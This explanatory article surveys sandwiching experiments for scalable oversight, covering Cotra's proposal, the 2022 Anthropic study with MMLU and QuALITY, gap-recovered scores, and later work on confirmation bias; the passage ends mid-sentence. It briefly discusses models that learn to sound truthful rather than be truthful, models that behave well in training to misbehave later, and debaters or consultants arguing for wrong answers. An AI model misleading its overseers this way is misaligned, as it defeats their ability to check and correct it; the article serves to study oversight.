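# Sandwiching as a measure of progress in scalable oversight

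## What sandwiching is and what a usable measure would need

Sandwiching is a test of whether people can reliably supervise an AI model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed it in a March 2021 post. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the result.

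Sandwiching is a test used in the study of scalable oversight, which means reliably supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the phrase "scalable oversight" in 2016 for the problem of training a model well with limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead emphasize the supervisors' limited ability, since the system may be better than they are at most of the skills the task needs.

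Raters' lack of ability matters because developers use human ratings to train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for whether it does what the user asked. If raters cannot tell true from false, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than be truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

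Scalable oversight methods are hard to test because a test needs somebody who knows the right answer. If a model outperforms every expert, nobody can check the supervisors' work. If it does worse than its ordinary supervisors, they need no special method. Bowman and colleagues wrote that no system in 2022 broadly exceeded human abilities, so oversight techniques were often both unnecessary and cumbersome on existing systems. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using differences in expertise between people. A model that falls short of the best doctors may still know more medicine than most of its users, and the doctors can check the answers those users reach with its help.

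### Cotra's proposal

Cotra used the term "narrowly superhuman" for models that are, or could become, better than some sizeable group of people at a particular task, for instance better than the workers on an online crowdsourcing site. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, summarising and telling stories, for which nobody can write down a simple automatic training signal. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned Go from wins and losses, and that signal was enough to bring out its full strength, even though top players probably could not have recognised some of its moves as good.

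Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it probably had the potential to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued whatever prompt it received, often in the manner of a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could train it to give the best advice it could, and how anyone would know whether it was doing so.

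The closest existing work was a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human ratings to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries beat those the posters had written. But the raters could still judge the summaries well, so the project hardly went beyond what they could evaluate. Cotra proposed sandwiching as the next step.

In her version, researchers first fine-tune a model (that is, train it further) on demonstrations and feedback from experts to set a target. They then try to match that performance using a process that less capable people can carry out. She gave three examples. In the first, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and people who cannot code try to match the result. In the second, specialists in economics or physics train a model to answer long-form questions, and people who know very little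 about the subject try to do the same. The third is translation between English and French, where the less capable group speaks one language fluently and has at most a dictionary for the other.

The expert data serves only to set the target and must stay out of the second process altogether. When a reader said this was the requirement that makes the problem interesting, Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed it more. Without it, sandwiching would be ordinary product development, since a company that wants a good medical model can hire doctors to train it. Sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder than necessary. In the health example, Bowman and colleagues bar the non-clinicians from involving a clinician at any point or consulting the medical literature.

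Cotra guessed at several ways to help the less capable group. Researchers could train models to explain technical terms or to find and summarise relevant papers. They could split a problem among many people, get the model to justify itself in simpler terms, or train the workers better and separate their good judgments from the noise. She did not claim to know which would succeed, and she said the models of 2021 might be too weak for the more ambitious versions.

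Sandwiching requires experts who are more capable than the model, so it can't be run on a model that beats every expert. Cotra bet that its results would still be relevant to such models. If a set of tools let less capable people reproduce expert judgments without anyone building the experts' knowledge into the tools, and similar tools worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. If she is right, researchers could do most of the development while experts can still check it.

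The bet applies to models slightly more capable than the best humans, and much less to models far beyond them. Cotra also conceded that her projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. For models above expert level, she offered only tentative checks. One was to give ordinary people and top hedge-fund analysts the same AI assistance, have each group train a stock-picking model, and see whether the two models behave alike. If the assistance works, the analysts' expertise should make little difference to how the models behave.

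### The three roles

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with precise roles. The non-expert overseers understand the task and mean well, but they lack some knowledge or skill needed to do the task or to supervise a model on it. The model has most or all of the abilities the task requires but does not reliably use them. The experts can judge the work and make an honest effort to do so, and their supervision represents the best that anyone could provide.

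This design depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. A model counts as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some fine-tuning or a few good examples in the prompt, makes it perform well. It counts as misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs badly when simply asked. Sandwiching is about misalignment, since overseers cannot draw out knowledge that the model lacks.

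The procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the overseers keep trying to align the model until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Only then do experts compare it with a model that they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They ultimately want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because experts could not provide this feedback on a model that surpassed them all. The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three roles and measures a method by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

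### Ziegler's criteria for a good project

Cotra left open which tasks would suit, and the researcher Daniel Ziegler followed up with four criteria for choosing one.

Ziegler wanted an aligned metric, meaning a trustworthy way to tell whether the project worked, based on expert judgment or some other source of correct answers. He also wanted a model that can do better than the labellers, the people who supply its training data. Researchers can create an expertise gap by choosing labellers who lack the relevant knowledge, such as law or medicine. Or they can create an information gap by limiting what the labellers see or how long they may think. Ziegler thought that artificial limits weaken the analogy with future models a little. He found a real expertise gap more interesting, but thought current models might not be strong enough for it.

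Ziegler's third criterion was headroom, meaning that baseline techniques must leave room for improvement and must fall short mainly because the training objective is wrong rather than because the model lacks ability. He distinguished a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a bigger model would also do better, but a better objective would help a lot at any given size. In the strong form, which he preferred, bigger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible performance however large they become. His last criterion was a natural plan of attack, meaning a simple approach that one can expect to work. He saw no point in elaborate schemes for breaking tasks into pieces until somebody had shown they were needed.

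Ziegler then evaluated one of his own ideas. A model answers questions about documents nearly as long as the most text it can take in at once, while each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Criterion | Mark out of 5 | Ziegler's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | 5 | People who read the whole document can say whether the answer is right |
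| Model better than its labellers | 3 | The advantage comes only from an artificial limit, and questions that are interesting yet within the model's reach may be hard to find |
| Headroom | 2 | Simple baselines might already come close, and a bigger model would be one of the best ways to improve |
| Natural plan of attack | 4 | Several workable designs exist, though they may fail when it takes a few steps to see which passage matters |

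Ziegler had in mind a plan, suggested by William Saunders, that used three models. One learns to check whether a snippet supports an answer, another searches the document for the most convincing snippet, and the last picks the answer with the best support. Ziegler hoped people could find a somewhat better project, but hiding the text became a common design. Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about a story the judges could not read, and called the set-up a variant of sandwiching.

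### Oversight methods and the conditions for comparing them

Sandwiching tests an oversight method without prescribing one. Debate has drawn the most experiments, usually alongside one or both of two comparison conditions.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models or two people argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. The hope is that a debater gains nothing from a false claim that its opponent can convincingly refute.

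Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. They made the assigned answer wrong half the time to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings.

In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) consider this closer to how a model would behave in actual training.

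How good a method looks can depend on what it is compared with. Kenton and colleagues call ordinary consultancy a weak baseline, because the judge hears only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also tested the judge with no help and, in tasks with a hidden article, with access to the full article. The gap between those two conditions shows how much room there was to improve the judge's answers.

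### What a usable measure has to do

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that researchers had proposed many oversight methods but had no systematic way to compare them. A measure that filled this gap would have to fix the tasks and roles, yield one score, allow comparison across methods and years, take few enough resources to repeat, and come with a reason to think that a higher score means better oversight.

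Fixing the roles means specifying who the overseers are, what they may consult and who sets the standard. People who cannot code and people who have not read a story are both non-experts, but a result from one group does not apply to the other.

For the single score, the natural candidate is the share of the available improvement that a method achieves. Call the score without the method the floor, and the best achievable score the expert ceiling, whether experts set it or verified answers stand in for them. The distance between the two is the headroom. Then:

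gap recovered = (assisted score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues called this fraction "performance gap recovered" and used it in experiments where a weak model supervises a strong one. A value of 0 means the method closed none of the gap, and 1 means it closed all of it.

Suppose non-expert overseers answer 50% of the questions correctly on their own and 70% with the method, while experts answer 90%. The method has recovered 20 of the 40 points between non-experts and experts, for a score of 0.5. If the model alone answers 65% correctly and that is used as the floor instead, the method has recovered 5 of 25 points, for a score of 0.2. The experiment is the same in both cases, so a score of this kind means little until everyone uses the same floor.

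Researchers also need to agree on the ceiling. Burns and colleagues used the strong model's score after training on correct answers, which is supposed to show everything that model knows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar fraction but uses a perfect score as the ceiling. The fraction is also less precise when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. On 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is roughly a tenth of a 40-point gap but nearly half of a 10-point gap.

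Sandwiching results are harder to compare over the years than ordinary benchmark scores because the model's ability must stay between that of the non-experts and the experts. Better models raise the floor set by the model working alone, and once a model overtakes the experts on a task, they can no longer confirm the ceiling. A lasting measure would need a rule for replacing old tasks with new ones while keeping scores comparable.

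Using human participants makes sandwiching more realistic, but paying non-experts and experts for every new method is slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues therefore used weaker models as judges, a practice known as artificial sandwiching. This makes experiments cheap to repeat, but anyone using it as a measure would need to establish whether a weak model errs in the same way as a person with limited knowledge.

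The last and most easily overlooked requirement is that the measure include cases where the model is wrong or misleading, and report separately how often the overseers notice. Otherwise, high accuracy can reflect a model that happens to be right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a method called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would also have scored above 90%. Based on this result, they expect OpenTrust to beat any real oversight method that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though OpenTrust involves no oversight.

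## The first test: people chatting with a 2022 assistant

Nobody tested Cotra's proposal for twenty months. On 4 November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported the first experiment, in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help.

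### A reduced version of the design

The planned research programme, with its inner and outer loops, was much larger than this experiment. At the end of the programme, the researchers judge whether any method of the kind under study is good enough for the task. If none is, they also have to say how often the method fails and how much harm the failures would do.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but could not train it further or look inside it. The aim was therefore for a person and a model to do the task well together, rather than for the model to do it well alone. Bowman and colleagues thought success here would be nearly as strong a result as success in the full design, since developers could later train the model on the teams' answers. They did not try this. The teams in their experiment got between 14% and 25% of the questions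 wrong, and a model trained on their answers would have had those errors in its training data.

The second was to use the answer keys published with both tests in place of experts. This saved a great deal of money and effort, but it meant that nobody measured how well the model could do under expert supervision, and that the expert ceiling had to come from earlier papers.

Bowman and colleagues listed several families of oversight methods that the design could test, and they chose plain conversation as the obvious baseline. The list also included debate, as well as market-making, in which a single model keeps producing whatever argument would most change a judge's mind. Both of these methods sometimes reward a model for misleading arguments. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an advantage for sandwiching, because it makes even a normally helpful model a capable opponent for the overseers.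 In plain conversation, by contrast, the 2022 assistant made mistakes, but nobody had given it a reason to deceive.

### Two tests with answer keys

The first test was MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Bowman and colleagues expected the model to know many facts that their participants did not but to be poor at combining them, so the participants would have something to contribute.

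The 90% expert score that Bowman and colleagues used for MMLU is a rounded estimate, because no panel of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers on the exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exam), made what they called an educated guess where no such figure existed, and arrived at 89.8%. They also tested unspecialised workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who got 34.5%. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no other human scores on MMLU, got 57.2% from their own unaided participants. The non-expert baseline on the same test can therefore differ by more than 20 points depending on whom the researchers hire.

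The answer key has errors of its own. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents questions where MMLU's marked answer differs from the one in the original source, and questions that lack the context needed to answer them. Someone who knew every subject perfectly would still lose marks on these.

The second test, QuALITY, covers reading comprehension. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write questions about articles and stories averaging about 5,000 tokens. Much of the material is old science fiction. To find out which questions couldn't be answered by skimming, they gave other people 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. On about half of the 6,737 questions, most of these people chose the wrong answer.

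For QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes per question, for a text that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. This limit created an information gap, whereas MMLU relies on an expertise gap. A two-minute limit would presumably have lowered the unaided score, and a fifteen-minute limit would have raised it, even with the same assistant and method.

QuALITY's expert figure, 93.5%, comes from ordinary crowdworkers who had no time limit. Pang and colleagues asked three new people to answer each of 367 questions and compared their majority vote with the answer key, which was a majority vote of earlier readers. The figure is a fair ceiling for a test that anyone can pass by reading the story. But it is a group's score, so a single reader looks worse against it than against other single readers.

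### Participants, assistant and procedure

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic had trained it on human ratings to be helpful in conversation. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each test and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Any benefit from practice would therefore raise the unaided scores and make the assistant look less helpful. Because the two sets contained different questions, one may also happen to be easier than the other.

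Participants saw a chat window beside the question, its four options and a five-step confidence scale. The assistant did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask. For QuALITY, the software put the whole story at the start of the conversation, and when the five minutes ran out, it submitted whatever answer the participant had selected.

A reset button let participants wipe the assistant's memory of the conversation while keeping the old messages on their own screen. Bowman and colleagues had noticed that the assistant very rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake could shape everything it wrote afterwards. After a reset, a participant could ask the same question again without the earlier conversation affecting the answer.

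The instructions for QuALITY warned participants that the assistant would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked it for the answers, and told them the researchers hoped they would reach 80 or 90%. Knowing the assistant's accuracy helped participants decide how far to trust it, but people supervising a model that nobody can check would not have that figure.

For comparison, Bowman and colleagues tested the assistant without human help on the full set of questions from which they had drawn the samples. In the simplest condition, they gave it each question and took the answer it rated most likely. On MMLU, they also tried showing it five solved examples first. In the most elaborate condition, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained to predict human ratings picked the best attempt, and the assistant used that attempt to answer. On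 MMLU, this condition also included the five examples. They noted that the examples gave the assistant an artificial advantage, since the answers in them ultimately came from experts.

### What people and the assistant scored

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence in the answers and how often they were right, so lower is better.

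| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, individual average | 57.2 (6) | 48.6 (17) |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 (10) | 50.0 (15) |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2 (6) | 59.2 (7) |
| Assistant alone, five solved examples | 61.9 (4) | not tested |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 (16) | 66.9 (17) |
| People with the assistant, individual average | 75.4 (12) | 76.8 (7) |
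| People with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 (18) | 86.0 (11) |
| Expert estimate from earlier papers | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tests, people with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. Every participant whose results Bowman and colleagues kept scored above 71% with the assistant.

For each question, the weighted vote multiplies the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option and picks the option with the highest product, so a participant who is only guessing has almost no influence. On MMLU, voting raised unaided scores by about 9 points and assisted scores by fewer than 3. On QuALITY, it raised unaided scores by about 1 point and assisted scores by about 9.

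Plausibly, people without help know different things about law or physics, so pooling their answers improves accuracy, whereas four people who consult the same assistant pick up the same mistakes. On QuALITY, people who have barely read the story are mostly guessing, so pooling their answers helps little. With the assistant, each of them may find a different piece of the evidence. The experiment did not test this explanation.

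The samples were small. On 100 questions, the assisted vote's 12-point advantage on MMLU (78.0 against 66.0) is just under two standard errors, so it could partly be luck. The 36-point advantage on QuALITY is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to luck alone.

### Confidence rose along with accuracy

With the assistant, people's average confidence in their answers rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY this improved their calibration, because they had been underconfident without the assistant and were about right with it. On MMLU they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, and their calibration error doubled.

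The votes had a worse problem, which was overconfidence. On MMLU, 84 group answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were correct, so about 16 of the 22 wrong answers were given with maximum confidence. On QuALITY, 89 group answers reached the maximum and 88% of those were correct, so the same was true of about 11 of the 14 wrong answers. Part of this comes from the voting rule, since multiplying four people's probabilities makes sense only if they judge independently, and these four had all talked to the same assistant.

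This matters more than average accuracy for an oversight method. If the errors had been concentrated in the answers the overseers were unsure of, they could have rechecked only those, but here they would have had to recheck nearly everything.

### How people used the assistant

Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 messages and 2 resets. On QuALITY they averaged 6.3 messages, and participants rarely used the reset button, probably because of the timer.

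Participants answering MMLU questions learned to trust the assistant's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and individual facts before showing it the whole question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat after each, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Correcting the assistant worked too, but it accepted corrections so readily that it also went along with participants' misunderstandings.

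In one conversation, a participant had to say what kind of covenant a land deed contained. The participant first asked the assistant about the terms in the answer options, then reset it and gave it the full case with all the options. Both lines of questioning led to "negative covenant", the correct answer.

MMLU suits this way of working. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of the test's questions from the answers of 1,000 models and concluded that the overall score mainly reflects how well a model recalls facts. The assistant was best at recalling facts, so it might have helped participants less on a test that depended more on long reasoning.

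On QuALITY, participants used the assistant mostly as a search tool, asking for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for it in the story. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word that they could search for. They also found it useful to build confirmed facts into the next question, such as by asking why a character was absent from a party rather than whether he was there. The assistant did badly on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, because it tended to invent things.

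The story gave participants a source they could check, but MMLU did not. Bowman and colleagues include an example of what can go wrong without one. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant followed others' advice and asked about the styles in separate conversations. The assistant rejected the authoritarian style and named the democratic one as the most productive, so the participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Asking the same thing several times reveals when an assistant is unsure, but not when it is wrong in the same way each time.

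### One experiment, several gap scores

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues reported accuracy and calibration but did not calculate what share of the headroom their participants had closed. That share can be worked out from their figures by dividing the improvement over the floor by the headroom.

Take QuALITY first, with the individual average as the assisted score and the assistant's best score as the floor. This asks how much the people added to what the assistant could already do:

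(76.8 − 66.9) / (93.5 − 66.9) = 9.9 / 26.6, or about 37%

Now take the weighted vote as the assisted score, with the same people's unaided vote as the floor. This asks how much the assistant added to what the people could already do:

(86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0) = 36.0 / 43.5, or about 83%

Both questions are reasonable, and both calculations use the same experiment and the same ceiling. In Bowman and colleagues' summary, the 10-point lead over the assistant comes from individual averages, but the improvement of "up to 36 points" comes from the votes.

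| Assisted score | Floor | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual average | Assistant alone, best prompt | 40% | 37% |
| Individual average | People alone, individual average | 55% | 63% |
| Weighted vote | Assistant alone, best prompt | 51% | 72% |
| Weighted vote | People alone, weighted vote | 50% | 83% |

The choice of floor also affects which test the method seems to suit. Chatting with the assistant does about equally well on both tests in the first row, but far better on QuALITY in the last row.

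A floor based on the assistant also depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers out of it. With the simple prompt as the floor, the individual score on QuALITY would be 51% instead of 37%. Bowman and colleagues thought their participants' questioning strategies suggested ways to write better automatic prompts. Such prompts would raise the floor, so the same human performance would get a lower score.

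Using a perfect score as the ceiling instead of the published estimates also lowers the two QuALITY results, from 37% to 30% and from 83% to 72%. Chen and colleagues later used a perfect score to calculate a similar fraction. The samples were also small, so the 37% has a standard error of 8 to 16 points, depending on how similar the participants' mistakes were.

The experiment showed clearly whether the assistant helped, but it did not produce a single number that a later study could try to beat. Bowman and colleagues published enough figures for others to choose a convention for calculating one, without choosing one themselves.

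### The missing participants and the revealed answers

The averages leave out two of the ten recruits. On each test, one of the five participants did far better without the assistant than the other four, and better than the assistant's best result. These two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but they judged from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They excluded both because sandwiching needs overseers who lack something the model can supply.

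That is a sound reason, but they applied it after seeing the scores, and leaving the two out lowers the estimate of how well ordinary careful people do unaided. With the two included, the unaided average rises from 57% to about 63% on MMLU and from 49% to about 57% on QuALITY. The assistant's best result on MMLU is then 3 points above the unaided average instead of 8.

The exclusions probably had little effect on the gap score. Bowman and colleagues did not report the excluded participants' scores with the assistant, but if it neither helped nor harmed them, the second row of the table would read 53% and 61% instead of 55% and 63%. Recruitment is a more awkward problem, because one in five of the people hired as non-experts knew more, or read faster, than the researchers had assumed. Researchers who recruit this way have to decide in advance what score disqualifies a participant.

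The other departure from sandwiching was that participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues did this so that participants would learn which strategies worked and try a wider range of them. Supervisors of a model that surpasses every expert would get no such feedback, so Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise on a different task in future.

The study checked for a learning effect by comparing the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants improved, but the average gain was only 0.7%. This suggests that the answers taught people little over the long run. It is weaker evidence about the first dozen questions, when participants could already have learned how often to believe the assistant.

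### What Bowman and colleagues claimed

They drew two modest conclusions. Existing tests and models were good enough for sandwiching experiments, and a language model could help people with hard questions that neither could reliably answer alone. They did not think that plain conversation would be satisfactory for overseeing more capable systems, and they gave six reasons:

1. The two relaxations confined the experiment to unambiguous multiple-choice questions and left out any further training of the model.
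2. Participants saw the correct answers, so they never had to judge for themselves when their method had become reliable enough to use.
3. Conversation brings out only what the assistant will say when asked. Better incentives, or tools for examining the inside of a model, might bring out more.
4. Leaving out the two strongest participants made it harder to notice cases in which the assistant does not help at all.
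5. Participants were sometimes highly confident and wrong, because they accepted plausible claims that they could not check.
6. Multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so the assistant had to some extent trained for this task, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in training.

The fifth reason is the most serious for anyone who would use the method, and the second is the most serious for anyone who would use the experiment as a measure. The list omits the small samples and the possibility that people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested this possibility in *Confirmation bias* after finding that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with fewer correct answers. Bowman and colleagues did not report how often participants overruled the assistant when it was wrong, so we cannot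 tell from their results whether participants were checking its answers or deferring to it.

These results are for a 2022 assistant, and leading models have since closed the gap on MMLU that made the experiment possible. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the 15 leading models all scored above 87% by early 2026 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test with ten options per question. Models typically score much lower on MMLU-Pro than on the original MMLU, so a leading model working alone would now score at or above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts on the original. With that model's score as the floor, the denominator of the gap-recovered formula is zero or negative.

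## Other studies in which a model helped people check its answers

In the 2022 experiment, people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant for the rest. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues tried to rule this out with two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory, using models that were right 75% of the time. In both experiments, people with a model's help did no better, on average, than the model alone.

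### Chatting about unfamiliar subjects

For the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for online studies. Each person answered one two-choice question in each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. The researchers had already tested the model on every question, and they gave each participant three that it had got right and one that it had got wrong. Anyone who always chose the model's original answer would therefore have scored 75%.

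The paper is inconsistent about which model this experiment used. Its introduction to the study attributes the 75% accuracy to GPT-4, but the methods section says participants chatted with GPT-3.5, and an appendix says the questions were selected based on GPT-3.5's answers. The experiment therefore almost certainly used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 throughout, and GPT-4 was used only in the second experiment.

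Before and after talking to the model, participants gave the probability that each answer was correct. They could not look anything up elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues passed on the 2022 participants' questioning strategies as advice.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, slightly better than chance, to 71%, a statistically significant 4 points below the model's 75%. With a perfect score as the ceiling and people alone as the floor, the method recovered (71 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 36%, of the gap. With the model alone as the floor, it recovered (71 − 75) / (100 − 75), or −16%. The method looks useful by the first measure, but participants would have done better to copy the model's answers.

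Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. Recchia and colleagues read through the 72 conversations to see how participants had reached the right answer. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participant only had to agree. Another 12 were due to slips, outside help, prior knowledge or luck. In the other 40, participants found contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer from several lines of questioning.

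So questioning caught roughly one in five of the model's mistakes, a figure that the 2022 study did not report. This may overstate how well the method works, because the questioner has no contradictions to find if the model's wrong answers agree with each other, whether or not the model does this deliberately.

Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Psychologists had found that considering the opposite view makes people less inclined to favour what they already believe. These participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong, and generally moved less towards its answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned tests. The probabilities they gave were less accurate. The model was right three times out of four, so people who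 confidently trusted it scored well on calibration without checking anything.

The experiment also tried to turn good human oversight into something a model can learn, an idea that Bowman and colleagues had left untried. Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and asked it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions. They had promised a reward to anyone whose method raised its accuracy by 10 points. No one's method did, although one participant's long conversations brought its accuracy to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues thought those conversations had mainly given the model more room to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step would have.

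### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues suspected that the first group had lacked time, motivation and independent sources. For the second experiment, they hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions in similar subjects. Participants saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question on the web, without using any other AI. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to test its answer.

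People with this research guidance got 73% right and people without it got 74%. The guidance may have been too weak to help. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Following the other suggestions used up time. In the first of the experiment's two waves, people with guidance did slightly worse than people without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer.

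Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to do the same research without AI, and they averaged 73%. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. Individual scores varied about two to three times as much in this group as in the other two. This would be expected if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own score of 75%, but ten people are too few to establish it.

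The group also complicates the choice of floor. People alone scored 55% in the first experiment because they had no sources, and 73% here because they had the web. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the questions and participants also differed, but a method that looks good against a floor of 55% could easily be no improvement on one of 73%.

The experiment was also expensive. Participants earned $17.50 per question, or $840 each, for a total of about $89,000 before bonuses. That paid for one comparison between two conditions. Recchia and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one.

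### More confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, participants gave their probabilities three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after doing their own research. Research made them more confident in the model's answer when it was right. It also made them more confident when the answer was wrong, but by a smaller amount. This held even in the wave in which participants were paid for correct answers.

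Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One of the Lojban questions shows how that could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. The model explained that word and also the parts the translations shared. Anyone who looked up the shared parts would have found that the model was right about them, which would have made it look reliable but wouldn't have helped them tell which translation was correct.

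Confirmation bias is closely related to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The evidence it reviews includes medical diagnosis with AI assistance. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

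The experiment does not prove that bias caused the rise in confidence. Participants knew that the model was usually right, so they could reasonably take partial support as a sign that its answer was correct. Easily found web pages may also mislead people on some of the questions that misled GPT-4. Both main groups saw the model's answer before doing their research, so to separate these explanations, researchers would need a large group who did the research first and saw the answer afterwards.

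Whatever its cause, the effect is a problem for oversight because overseers will often know or be able to guess what the model has claimed. Somebody assessing whether a powerful model is safe will probably know that the model describes itself as safe, and will have seen it be right about most other things. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. They recommend that tests of oversight methods include a condition in which the overseers start out believing the model, and that every method be required to beat open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses. They knew of no published test in which any method had done so with human judges and a modern frontier model.

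### A second look at the 2022 conversations

Bowman and colleagues gave Recchia and colleagues the data from their original experiment and from a replication. In the original MMLU conversations, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, as the advice recommended, were also less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference in either dataset.

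Recchia and colleagues think the MMLU pattern fits the strategy of answering what you know and otherwise deferring. Some rough arithmetic shows that this could produce the whole of the 2022 result. People alone got 57.2% of MMLU's four-option questions right. If they guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew about 43% of the answers. The assistant also got 57.2% right when given a simple prompt. Participants who answered the 43% themselves and copied the assistant on the rest would therefore score:

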